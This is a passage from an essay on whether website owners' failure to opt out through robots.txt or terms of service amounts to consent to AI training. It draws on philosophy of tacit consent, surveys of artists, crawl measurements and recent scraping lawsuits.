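The argument from publishing has a similar weakness. Posting a page where machines can read it invites some reading by machines, but that invitation has limits. Anyone who walks into a village shop may read the cards on its noticeboard, but it doesn't follow that a visitor may photograph them all every week and sell the collection. *Field* was about search, where a site's owner has an obvious reason to welcome the copying. Chang and He need a similar benefit for their theory that robots.txt can form a contract, because a common-law contract requires something of value in exchange. They find it mainly in the visibility that crawling brings to a site. They add, correctly, that the content itself has value, but when it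 is used for training, most of that value goes to the developer.

Kahle's strongest evidence against making robots.txt law also weakens the idea that an operator's file records a choice. He describes a block on a collection of public domain material at the Library of Congress. The block was not library policy, and a deputy librarian of Congress tried repeatedly to have the line removed from the library's own website, but couldn't. Kahle says the same thing happens all over the web, because a technician adds a rule to deal with a temporary fault and nobody removes it. If an institution that large can't make its file match what it wants to allow or refuse, a blank file on a gardening blog is weak evidence of what the blog's owner wants.

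## Is failing to opt out a form of consent?

The owner of a gardening blog with a blank robots.txt file may be happy for AI companies to train on her posts, but that alone doesn't mean she has agreed to it. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons distinguishes approval, which is an attitude, from consent, which is an act. A man who would be glad to see his neighbour trim their shared hedge gives permission only when he says yes or does something they both understand as a yes.

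Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. A patient's agreement allows a surgeon to open his chest, which would otherwise be a serious assault. Nearly all philosophers accept that valid consent has this power, according to *Consent and Normativity*. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent as releasing somebody else from a duty. This is possible only if the other person had a duty to begin with. Nobody needs my consent to walk past my house, so if I watch a stranger go by and keep quiet, I haven't released him from any duty.

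The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that in medical ethics, consent is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, has enough information and chooses voluntarily. Capacity is rarely a problem with website owners, except those who are children, but lack of information is a major one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person has to express consent. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) describes one view on which a person gives permission just by forming the right state of mind, and telling others only informs them of it. On the other view, consent requires outward behaviour. The dispute makes only a limited difference to AI training, because a blogger who has never thought about training hasn't consented on either view. A blogger who has privately decided to allow it has consented on the first view, but no developer can know that.

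### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Political philosophers developed the idea of tacit consent because hardly any citizen has ever expressly agreed to be governed. John Locke believed that only a man's own consent could subject him to a government, so he had to find consent in what people ordinarily do. In section 119 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory thereby consents to its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

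A Lockean could defend the opt-out rule in a similar way, arguing that anyone who puts up a website uses a network full of crawlers, gains readers from the search engines that run them, and so accepts the network's customs. But this argument is hard to apply to training, because Locke thought tacit consent binds people only while they enjoy the benefit. A man who sells his land and leaves is free of the obligation, whereas a blogger who closes her site can't withdraw her posts from a model that a company has already trained.

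Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), made two objections to Locke's argument. The better known is that some people can't leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't freely choose to emigrate. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and stays only because he would have to jump into the ocean and drown if he left.

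Hume also objects that implied consent is possible only where a person thinks the matter depends on their choice. People born under a government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth, so he thinks it is absurd to infer a choice from their staying.

The ship is a poor comparison for robots.txt, because leaving the ship means drowning, while opting out only takes a few lines in a text file. The point about belief still applies well. Hume allowed that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws comes close to true tacit consent. The nearest equivalent today is somebody who launches a website in December 2026, has read the AI companies' announcements about the new training signal, and leaves the signal out.

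### Simmons's conditions for silence

Simmons also thinks that Locke stretched consent much too far, but he accepts that silence can be genuine consent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both actions and omissions as possible forms of tacit consent. In his 1979 book, Simmons reserves the term for consent that people give by staying silent and inactive. In his example, the chairman of a board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", and they have to attend on Tuesday.

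For silence to mean this, Simmons requires five things:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of it.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

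Members' silence would not be consent if they could object only by turning a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman had objectors sacked and imprisoned. But a member who keeps quiet because he is afraid of losing his lift to the station has still consented. If any of the five conditions is not met, silence doesn't count as consent unless the person somehow confirms that she meant it that way.

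Suppose the gardener started her blog in 2015 and has never opened robots.txt. Nobody has asked her whether she consents. The chairman was in the room with his board, whereas AI companies explain their crawlers on their own websites, which she has no reason to visit. She may well have read that companies train chatbots on the web, but she may still not know that somebody will treat her inaction as consent, or where she would have to object.

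A site owner can edit her opt-out file on any day, but each model has a date after which refusing is too late, and she has no way of knowing when it is. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the development of a music generator at Stability AI and now opposes unlicensed training, gives the example of GPT-4 in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024). OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During the seven months in between, a site owner could have refused to contribute to a model that was already finished.

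Objecting takes her five minutes if she runs her own server. But if her hosting company doesn't let customers edit the file, she can't object at all, and the company decides for her.

The requirement about consequences favours the defenders of the opt-out rule. The blogger can block GPTBot without losing her place in ordinary search results. Some other refusals have worse consequences, but for most bloggers they wouldn't be "extremely harmful". Her lack of knowledge is enough to stop her silence from counting as consent, so nobody has to show that she was forced.

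Suppose a developer copied an illustrator's online portfolio in 2021. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. In 2021 the illustrator couldn't have been aware that training called for her consent, because no developer had raised the matter with her. Nobody had announced a period for objections either, so she couldn't have known when it would end. She could have refused all crawlers, or only Common Crawl's. A general ban was easy to write, but it would also have shut out the search engines through which clients found her, which might well count as extreme harm. Refusing only Common Crawl would have done her little harm, but she had no reason to connect it with an image generator.

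Her position is like that of people at a meeting whose chairman later reports that they approved a proposal he never mentioned. Her silence since 2023 isn't consent either. Refusing now wouldn't remove her pictures from the existing model, so her silence can hardly count as approval of their use in it.

Other philosophers set the bar lower. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, answers Simmons by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption, rebuttable by evidence, that someone has actually consented. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, proposes defining it as the absence of active dissent. Rightholders have actively dissented from AI training, filing 73 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by late December 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025).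 Cíbik is writing about the legitimacy of states, where it makes some sense to ask about a population as a whole. But if a developer owes a duty to each novelist, one novelist's silence can't release it from its duty to another.

Davis's version makes the question factual. A presumption of consent is reasonable if most people who say nothing know and agree.

### What artists know about robots.txt

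Liu and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago, surveyed artists. They recruited people through artists' professional networks, asked them to pass the survey on, and received 203 usable responses from artists who share work online. Two thirds of the respondents considered themselves professionals, and 87% made money from their art. Just over half lived in North America and a quarter in Europe.

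Of the 203 artists, 119 (59%) had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers gave them a short explanation, 113 understood the basics, and three quarters of those 113 said they would probably use it. More than 97% of all the artists wanted some mechanism for blocking AI crawlers. Distrust explains part of the difference, since 77% of those new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it.

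Knowing about the file often didn't help. Of the 38 artists who had known about it beforehand and had their own website, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over what their file contained.

The respondents were far from a random sample of people with websites. The artists came from networks where worry about AI is common, and the questionnaire asked about AI's effect on their jobs before it asked about crawlers. So the 97% figure probably overstates what artists in general want, and it is weak evidence of what other website owners want. But the same bias should make the awareness figure too high, because people who worry about AI have more reason to look up the defences against it.

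Many of these artists had looked for ways to protect their work. Of the 169 who had taken some action against AI, 71% (120 people) used Glaze, a program that slightly alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns the artist's style badly. Since 119 of the 203 artists had never heard of robots.txt, at least 36 must have used Glaze without knowing that robots.txt existed. They were altering their pictures one at a time to spoil them for training, but anyone who takes a missing robots.txt refusal for consent would have counted them as willing.

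Big publishers are different. Liu and colleagues tracked the robots.txt files of 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. After an initial surge in late 2023, between 12% and 14% of the most popular sites completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the rest. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, many of them because their owners had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, and 79 sites had a rule expressly allowing it. These operators plainly know what the file is for. The strongest case for treating silence as consent is a news company whose engineers maintain a list of barred crawlers and knowingly leave one off, though even that company may just be waiting for an offer.

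### What an opt-out rate leaves out

Even when few people opt out, the rest may still object. The figure cited most often is from AudioSparx, a music library whose catalogue Stability AI used to train its music generator, Stable Audio. According to Stable Audio, all of the library's artists could opt out, and Newton-Rex reports that only 10% did. He contrasts this with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said that copyright holders must be asked before their works go into AI systems and 93% wanted payment.

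Newton-Rex attributes the gap to ignorance. Udemy, which sells online courses, is a good example, because many of its teachers heard about the opt-out window only after it had closed. But AudioSparx supports him less well than he thinks. Stability AI agreed to share revenue in exchange for the music, Sifted reports in an interview with Newton-Rex, who ran the project. A composer who wants permission and payment could have been happy to stay in on those terms. The poll also covered different people, and someone who wants to be asked may not intend to refuse.

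The 10% opt-out rate doesn't show that the other 90% agreed, either. An opt-out rate is the share of people who object multiplied by the share of objectors who know how to refuse and manage to do it. If 90% of creators object and 5% of those objectors manage to refuse, 4.5% opt out. The rate is the same if only 4.5% object and all of them manage to refuse.

| Creators who object | Objectors who know how to refuse | Opt-out rate |
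|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 4.5% | 100% | 4.5% |

If nobody opts out by accident, the opt-out rate is the minimum share of people who object, but the true share could be as high as 100%. At AudioSparx, at least 10% objected to the deal. A better estimate requires knowing what fraction of objectors opt out, and there is some reason to think this is often low. Even among the 38 artists in Liu and colleagues' study who knew about robots.txt and had their own sites, only 11 had used it.

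This also weakens the statistics that critics favour. Newton-Rex cites a Cloudflare report that, of its customers who took some action about AI crawlers, 85.2% blocked them and 10% allowed them. Customers who don't mind being crawled have little reason to act, so these figures don't show what those who did nothing want. He also cites Cloudflare's finding that 16% of the 100 most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers in mid-2024, compared with about 3% of the top million. He infers that the owners of small sites know less about blocking, but they may simply care less, and the rates are consistent with both explanations.

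Even an opt-out on record may not take effect. Jerry Anders, who performs as Anders Manga, sued Stability AI and another company in December 2025. He alleges that he opted out of the AudioSparx deal that year, that his lawyer then asked again for his music to be removed from the training data, and that the use continued.

People keep defaults for reasons other than ignorance. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. People whose form made them donors unless they opted out were about twice as likely to end up as donors as people who had to opt in. Everyone could see the question and change the answer, so no one missed the chance to choose. Another group, who had to choose without a default, agreed to donate about as often as the people who had to opt out ended up as donors.

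That last result helps defenders of opt-out rules, because it shows that such a rule can produce roughly what people choose when they have to choose. An opt-out rule for AI training might not do the same. Nobody has put a forced choice to creators in general, and the surveys of artists and songwriters suggest that the results would differ from those for organ donation.

### Would they have agreed if asked?

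We excuse a paramedic who treats an unconscious man without asking, because she can't ask him and has excellent grounds for expecting that he would say yes. A developer who reasons the same way about millions of site owners who never gave an answer has a weaker excuse, because it can ask at least some people and has poor grounds for expecting illustrators to agree.

According to Simmons, an act may imply that a person would have consented if asked without being an act of consent. The distinction matters because a homeowner who would have sold his house for the right price hasn't given it away, and a songwriter who would have licensed her catalogue for a fee hasn't agreed to contribute it for free.

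Hypothetical consent is most plausible for someone like a plumber who posts advice to help strangers, since he would very likely agree to AI training if asked. But his blank robots.txt file looks the same as that of a novelist who might refuse. Hypothetical consent might therefore excuse copying the plumber's page, but it can't justify copying everyone's by default.

### What the search case supports

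A better argument comes from the implied licence in *Field v. Google*, the 2006 search case. Blake Field, a lawyer and writer, had put his work on his website. Google stored copies and let searchers open them through a link marked "Cached", and Field sued. He knew that a NoArchive tag would have prevented this, and he had deliberately left it off. The court inferred from his conduct that he had licensed the copying.

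Field therefore knew about the use and how to refuse it, and refusing would have taken him very little effort. Those are close to Simmons's conditions, so the case is a believable example of silence as consent. The same reasoning could apply to the news company whose engineers leave a crawler off their list on purpose. It doesn't apply to the 119 artists who had never heard of the file, still less to anyone whose work a developer copied before it offered a way to refuse. A court could find a licence in those cases too, but it would be imposed by law rather than granted by the people whose work was used.

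### Doing without consent

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thinks opt-out is the fair rule for public data. In *Training Large Language Models on the Public Web* (2024), he argues that the public web is there to learn from, even if the learner isn't human. He holds AI to the same standard as people, who may learn from anything he publishes but may not plagiarise it. At the time, his robots.txt file barred only one company, Perplexity.

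Gruber also says the view is weakest on timing, because Apple trained its models on web pages before telling site owners how to refuse. *On thin copyright ice*, from heise online, reported the same sequence. Gruber thinks Apple should leave out any site that now refuses, no matter when it crawled the pages. So a defender of the opt-out rule can agree that the illustrator has a grievance.

The designer Louie Mantia replied the next day. In *Training AI*, Mantia (2024) argues that "public" means free to access, not free to use. He adds that people constantly post work they don't own, so whoever controls the sites where they post it ends up deciding for him.

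On Gruber's comparison with human readers, a developer doesn't need an author's consent to train on a book, just as a reader doesn't need it to learn from one. An opt-out can still matter. Someone delivering leaflets doesn't need permission to use a letterbox, but should skip one marked "no leaflets". Neighbours without a sign haven't consented to leaflets, but the person who delivers one doesn't wrong them.

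This is the only reply that still works as a defence of the whole default, given the evidence about ignorance. Newton-Rex himself accepts opt-outs in some areas, such as organ donation, pension contributions and marketing email. In a shorter post under the same title, he says they can make sense when failing to opt out does the person no harm, or sometimes when people get a clear and meaningful chance to refuse. He argues that AI training meets neither condition, because the models compete with the people whose work they were trained on, and because creators get nothing like the unsubscribe link in an email.

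A developer who gives this reply can't also claim that creators agreed, or cite a low opt-out rate as evidence that they endorse the use of their work. The developer's case then depends entirely on whether training needs permission in the first place, and counting robots.txt files can't settle that question.

The artists' ignorance is also still a problem, though a different one. A "no leaflets" sign does little for householders who have never heard that they may put one up. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) quotes Mark Nottingham, a long-time IETF participant, on a related point about European law. He observed that rightholders can refuse on paper just as before, but that making them act first is "a significant practical shift in power". If the opt-out is meant to protect people who mind, a developer who offers it has good reason to make sure they hear about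 it.

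## Whose decision does an opt-out or a terms-of-service clause express?

Telling creators about the opt-out helps only those who control the place where their work appears. The operator of each web server decides what goes in its robots.txt file. That operator may not be the work's creator or owner, and may never have thought about AI.

Up to four parties have some say over a picture on the web. The creator made it. The rightholder owns the copyright, which usually starts with the creator but may have passed to a publisher, an employer or a picture agency. The site owner runs the website where the picture appears. The platform or host supplies the software and servers, and often writes the site's robots.txt file. An artist who sells prints from a site she built and runs on her own server is all four, and most arguments about opting out rest on the unstated assumption that everyone is in her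 position.

### One picture, three copies

Suppose a freelance illustrator posts a drawing on her own site and on a social network, and an admirer copies it to a fan page. A crawler that honours robots.txt checks the file on each server it fetches from, so a different file applies to each copy.

| Where the fox appears | Who controls the preference signal | What the illustrator can do |
|---|---|---|
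| Her own site, on a server she runs | She does | Write a refusal |
| Her own site, made with a website builder | The builder, which may offer her a setting | Find the setting, if there is one |
| A social network | The network | Use the network's own controls, or delete the post |
| A fan page | The fan or the fan's host | Ask the fan, or demand removal as the copyright owner |

If three copies of an illustrator's fox drawing are online and only one is on her own site, a refusal there covers only that copy. The IETF's draft vocabulary, under which any refusal outweighs any permission, helps only if the software can identify the three files as the same drawing. And if she drew it for a magazine that bought the copyright, the refusal on her site isn't the rightholder's, and the magazine may be willing to license the picture for training.

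Even a picture on its owner's website may be stored on somebody else's server. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned pictures. Its makers took image addresses and captions from pages that Common Crawl had collected. They published the addresses rather than the pictures, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download each picture from its address. The researchers studied smaller portions of the dataset, including the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures with English captions. Content delivery networks, which store copies of files for faster loading, accounted for 27.1% of the pictures from these domains, and website hosting services for another 18.6%. The dataset doesn't list the page where a picture appeared, so nobody can use it to look up that page's terms.

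The study's best-known figure is that 60% of the pictures from those 50 domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Nearly all of those terms ban scraping in general without mentioning AI, and they are set by whoever stores the file. We can't tell from Amazon's terms for its storage service what an illustrator who stores a drawing of a fox there would want.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the real owner of an image is extremely hard, so they count whoever placed it on a web page as its owner and assume that this person respected the copyright. By that definition, the fan who put the fox image on the fan page counts as its owner.

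Common Crawl respects robots.txt, yet Lee and colleagues found that 88.8% of the pictures whose host had a rule for its crawler came from hosts that barred the crawler completely. They suspect that the hosts added these bans after Common Crawl had archived the pages. Or the bans may never have been relevant, because Common Crawl only had to fetch the page that displayed a picture, and a ban on the server storing the picture wouldn't have stopped it from recording the picture's address. People who later download the pictures don't normally identify themselves as GPTBot or any other AI crawler, so bans on those names don't stop them either.

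Some marks do stay with a picture when it is copied. About 2.5% of the English-captioned pictures that the team could download had a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the file's metadata, which would come to roughly 122 million in the whole dataset. In a random sample of 955 pictures, 106 had a watermark. A fan who copies the fox will often copy such marks with it. But a copyright notice only shows that somebody claims the picture, and that person may or may not mind its use in training. Watermarks are also hard to find automatically. The detector with the best overall score found 59% of the watermarks in the sample, and about half of the pictures it flagged had none.

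### Who wrote the refusals

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the main earlier measurement of refusals, covers 14,000 domains. It compares the roughly 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three public training datasets with a random sample. By April 2024, 26.5% of the top domains restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt, against 3.4% of the random ones. Restrictive terms of service were more common, at 51.2% and 15.7%. In the datasets as a whole, the share of text under a complete robots.txt ban had grown from about 1% to 5–7% in less than a year. Longpre and colleagues expressly do not claim that sites without restrictions had consented before.

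The stated aim of "Consent in Crisis" was to measure the intentions of website administrators, but some of its results suggest that robots.txt records those intentions poorly. Among sites that barred at least one of the organisations checked, 91.5% barred OpenAI but only 52.2% barred Meta. Most administrators who left Meta out probably didn't know its crawler's name, though a few may have chosen to allow it. Another 4.5% of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said were not its own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it runs. Many sites had terms against crawling and no matching rule in robots.txt, or a restrictive robots.txt and no terms at all.

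Unlike Longpre and colleagues, Marcin Lawenda of the Poznań Supercomputing and Networking Center separated files that site owners wrote from files that somebody else wrote for them. In October 2026, for *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), he visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl, and 3,445,751 answered. He counted a site as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, carried a machine-readable refusal of training or text mining, or had a written refusal in one of a few standard files. A ban on all crawlers didn't count, because it doesn't mention AI.

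Only 45,837 sites opted out, or 1.3%. The rate ran from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda then compared the files with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms use. He classed an opt-out as a vendor default if the file matched a template that includes the refusal unless the customer changes it, and as a vendor option if customers had to switch the refusal on. Identical files on several sites suggest a plugin or a copied list, so he grouped these separately and treated the rest as individual files. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

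Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals come from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops for small merchants. Its default settings allow search, disallow AI training and leave AI answers unset. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops and found that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026, which fits a single software update. Without these defaults, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

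How many of a company's customers refuse depends mainly on how the setting starts out.

| Company | Refusal before the customer does anything | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare (its ready-made robots.txt) | Off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Off | 0.19% |

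Polish shopkeepers probably don't object to AI training hundreds of times as often as people who build sites with Squarespace. Lawenda describes his finding as delegated consent, meaning a signal of permission or refusal that a platform or another intermediary sets on behalf of its users.

The same platforms explain most of the differences between countries. After Lawenda accounted for each site's platform, the Czech lead over Germany shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and the Slovak lead from 2.36 to 0.38. The higher Czech rate is therefore weak evidence that Czechs care more about copyright than Germans do.

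With defaults like Shoptet's, a merchant can opt out by opening a shop and never looking at the setting. An opt-out rate can therefore overstate how many people object, and the Czech figure of 3.82% could be above or below the share of site owners who object to training.

### The sites missing from the list

Common Crawl doesn't collect pages from sites that bar its crawler, so a list derived from its archive leaves out many of the sites that opt out. Lawenda measured the gap in Slovakia, whose registry publishes all its domain names. He drew 10,000 of the 493,505 domains at random, and 7,787 responded. Of these, 4.30% opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The rate was 2.94% among sites that were also on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% among sites missing from it. Nearly all the difference came from sites that barred Common Crawl by name.

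Site owners also had a bigger part in the random sample, where vendor defaults made up 30% of opt-outs rather than 71%, and individual files made up 47%. The 78% figure for the Czech list is therefore probably too high for the Czech web as a whole, but nobody can tell by how much because the Czech registry doesn't publish its list. But not all individual files are personal decisions. When Lawenda had a sample of them labelled, 43% looked as if software had generated them.

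Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others, depending on the country, which agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites explicitly refuse AI training or text mining in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive terms on 15.7% of random domains, but they also counted clauses against crawling in general.

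Lawenda lists many limits. He calls his hypotheses exploratory because he formed them after a first look at the data, and his models show associations rather than causes. The Polish list drew on more sources than the others and isn't directly comparable. A language model produced the labels he used to check his classification, and his check for missed opt-outs doesn't rule out that he found only about 80% of them. Blocking inside a network such as Cloudflare's leaves no trace in the files he collected, so intermediaries may matter more than his figures suggest. The biggest gap is that he didn't ask any site owners, so he can't distinguish a merchant who read Shoptet's announcement, agreed with it and left the setting alone from one who never heard of it.

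### Terms that forbid scraping

Website owners also refuse AI training through their terms of service, the standard contract they set for users and visitors. People who open an account click a button to accept it. A crawler that fetches public pages doesn't click anything, so it isn't obvious that its operator has agreed to a contract.

X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, for scraping posts. "Contract law enforces agreements, not one-sided demands," Bright Data argued in a motion quoted by Courthouse News. In a similar case in January 2024, a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms don't prohibit logged-out scraping of public data from Facebook and Instagram, according to Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data.

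Platforms and AI developers both tend to treat silence as consent when it suits them. A platform infers agreement from conduct when it treats every visit to its pages as acceptance of its terms, and a developer does much the same when it treats a site without a refusal as available. The platform's inference is stronger, at least against a large AI company. Such a company has lawyers who can read the terms and engineers who can stop the crawler, so it comes much closer to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent than an illustrator who has never heard of robots.txt.

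Even if a contract exists, copyright law may displace it. In the United States, federal copyright law prevails over state contract law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's case against Bright Data largely on this ground. The posts belonged to X's users, and he held that X was trying to set up a "private copyright system" and to exclude people from material it had no right to withhold. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that he drew on an earlier ruling about LinkedIn, in which an appeals court warned of "information monopolies" if platforms could decide who may collect public data that they don't own.

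Alsup also doubted that X was looking after its users. In a passage quoted by The Hindu, he wrote that X was happy to have their content copied "so long as it gets paid". On that reading, X's ban on scraping expresses the company's wish to sell users' posts, which does not help a user who wants nobody to train on hers.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomed the ruling and argued that courts shouldn't enforce contracts that undercut federal copyright policy. Skadden (2024) was more cautious, calling the decision arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. Alsup later let X revive its claims that scrapers had overloaded its servers, but not its claims about copied posts (MediaPost, *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*). In April 2025 he allowed Bright Data to countersue on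 the theory that X's terms create an illegal monopoly over public data (Bloomberg Law, *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper*, 2025).

Reddit has done better so far. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, accusing it of scraping Reddit's forums to train Claude. None of the five claims was for copyright infringement. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight because such claims are harder to prove. A copyright claim would also be difficult for Reddit because its users wrote most of the posts.

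Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court. Under the Copyright Act test she applied, a state claim survives if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. She found such an element in each claim. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) describes these elements. In the contract claim, it was the user agreement's limit on scraping for commercial use. In the claim that Anthropic had interfered with Reddit's contracts, it was the privacy of Reddit's users, which Reddit had promised by contract to protect.

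Thompson also wrote that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by the user agreement, but this doesn't yet settle whether a crawler can be party to a contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that the order decides only which court hears the case, and that the statement rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain", but agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots on the site and prohibits scraping.

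Back in state court, Anthropic again argued that federal copyright law bars the suit. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule, Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*.

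A federal court in New York has meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion on part of the question. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, which allegedly used the tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted. The court let most of the case continue under a different federal law, which forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works, in this case Google's system for telling people from bots.

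To decide whether Reddit could authorise that barrier, the court looked at the rights users grant Reddit in the user agreement and at Reddit's agreement with Google. It found it plausible that the two agreements together were enough, since a copyright holder needs only to have authorised such measures broadly. Someone who posted on Reddit about fertility treatment may therefore have authorised Google's bot detection through these two contracts, even though she has never seen the one between Reddit and Google.

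Reddit's strongest claim to speak for its users concerns deletion. A user who removes a post about an addiction has made that decision herself, and a scraper that keeps the post defeats it. The New York court paid particular attention to this and thought that being able to delete posts helps people write candidly. A ban on commercial scraping is different, because Reddit adopted it for everyone and has also licensed posts to Google and OpenAI. Its terms bind users whose wishes they don't reflect, including those who would have given their posts to any researcher who asked and those who would have refused Google too.

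### Terms that let a platform train

The terms that forbid outsiders to scrape a social network commonly also give the company a broad licence to use what its users post. Since November 2024, X's terms have expressly allowed it to train AI models on posts. Unlike the owner of a blank robots.txt file, a user has done something that counts as agreeing, by clicking a button.

The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how much such a click means in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). They invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Three quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken about a quarter of an hour to read, and 93% accepted them. Under the terms, NameDrop could pass data to employers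 and the National Security Agency, and users would give up their first-born child in exchange for the service. 98% of the students missed these clauses.

The experiment makes it hard to treat acceptance as evidence that users know what a particular clause contains, although students joining a trial network for a study had little at stake, and professional illustrators may take more care over the terms of a site that hosts their portfolio. The students had agreed to a contract in the ordinary legal sense, which may well bind people to reasonable terms they haven't read, but they hadn't decided anything about their children.

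Reading a company's terms doesn't help if the company changes them after people have posted. In September 2025 LinkedIn announced that from 3 November it would train generative AI models on the profiles and public posts of members in the European Union, Canada and several other places. The setting was on by default, and switching it off later would affect only future training. The Dutch data protection authority urged people to object and warned that the data went back as far as 2003. Someone who described her first job on LinkedIn in 2005 couldn't have considered this use when she read the terms.

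Meta did much the same with Facebook and Instagram. It began training on the public posts of adults in the European Union on 27 May 2025, after telling them that they could object through a form. A German court refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Meta said it might still use information about people who objected, or who had no account, if somebody else had posted it publicly. The illustrator's objection would therefore cover her own account, but Meta could still get the fox from the fan's account.

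Members who saw these notices had a real chance to refuse, and some did. But each company defined the new use, chose the default and stood to gain if members did nothing. Shoptet's merchants hadn't made a choice either, but in their case the company used the same power to refuse.

### The dispute over Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network whose posts anyone can download in bulk, tried to let each user decide whether their posts could be used to train AI. In November 2024 the company said it didn't train generative AI on users' posts and had no intention of doing so, but this promise didn't cover anyone outside the company. Later that month an employee of the AI company Hugging Face published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts, then took it down after users complained.

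In March 2025 the company proposed a setting where users could state whether they accept four uses of their posts: generative AI, copying to other social networks, inclusion in bulk datasets, and archiving. The preference would be attached to the account, so people who copied posts could find each author's wishes. This would solve part of the illustrator's problem, because her answer would no longer depend on whoever runs the server.

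Many users were furious. One wrote that the beauty of the platform had been that it didn't share information, and begged the company not to cave in. Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, replied that AI companies were already scraping public posts and that the company wanted a new standard similar to robots.txt, which would have ethical weight but no legal force. The writer Molly White called the proposal good and found the anger strange, since it would only let people express a preference about scraping that was already happening. She thought its weakness was that it relied on scrapers to behave well.

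White is right about what the proposal would have changed. The angry users had a point too, although they misread the details. They believed joining Bluesky had already settled the matter, and they learned from the proposal that they would have to state a refusal they thought everyone understood. Some may also have wanted the company to refuse for everyone, as Shoptet does, because they expected most people would never open the settings.

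### May a platform answer for its users?

The case for letting platforms decide starts with how few people opt out on their own. If at most 2.1% of a company's customers do so, leaving the choice to them leaves nearly all objectors unprotected. A platform can protect thousands of people with one update, including those who don't know they need protection. It also has engineers who can keep track of crawlers' changing names, which the illustrator has little time to do.

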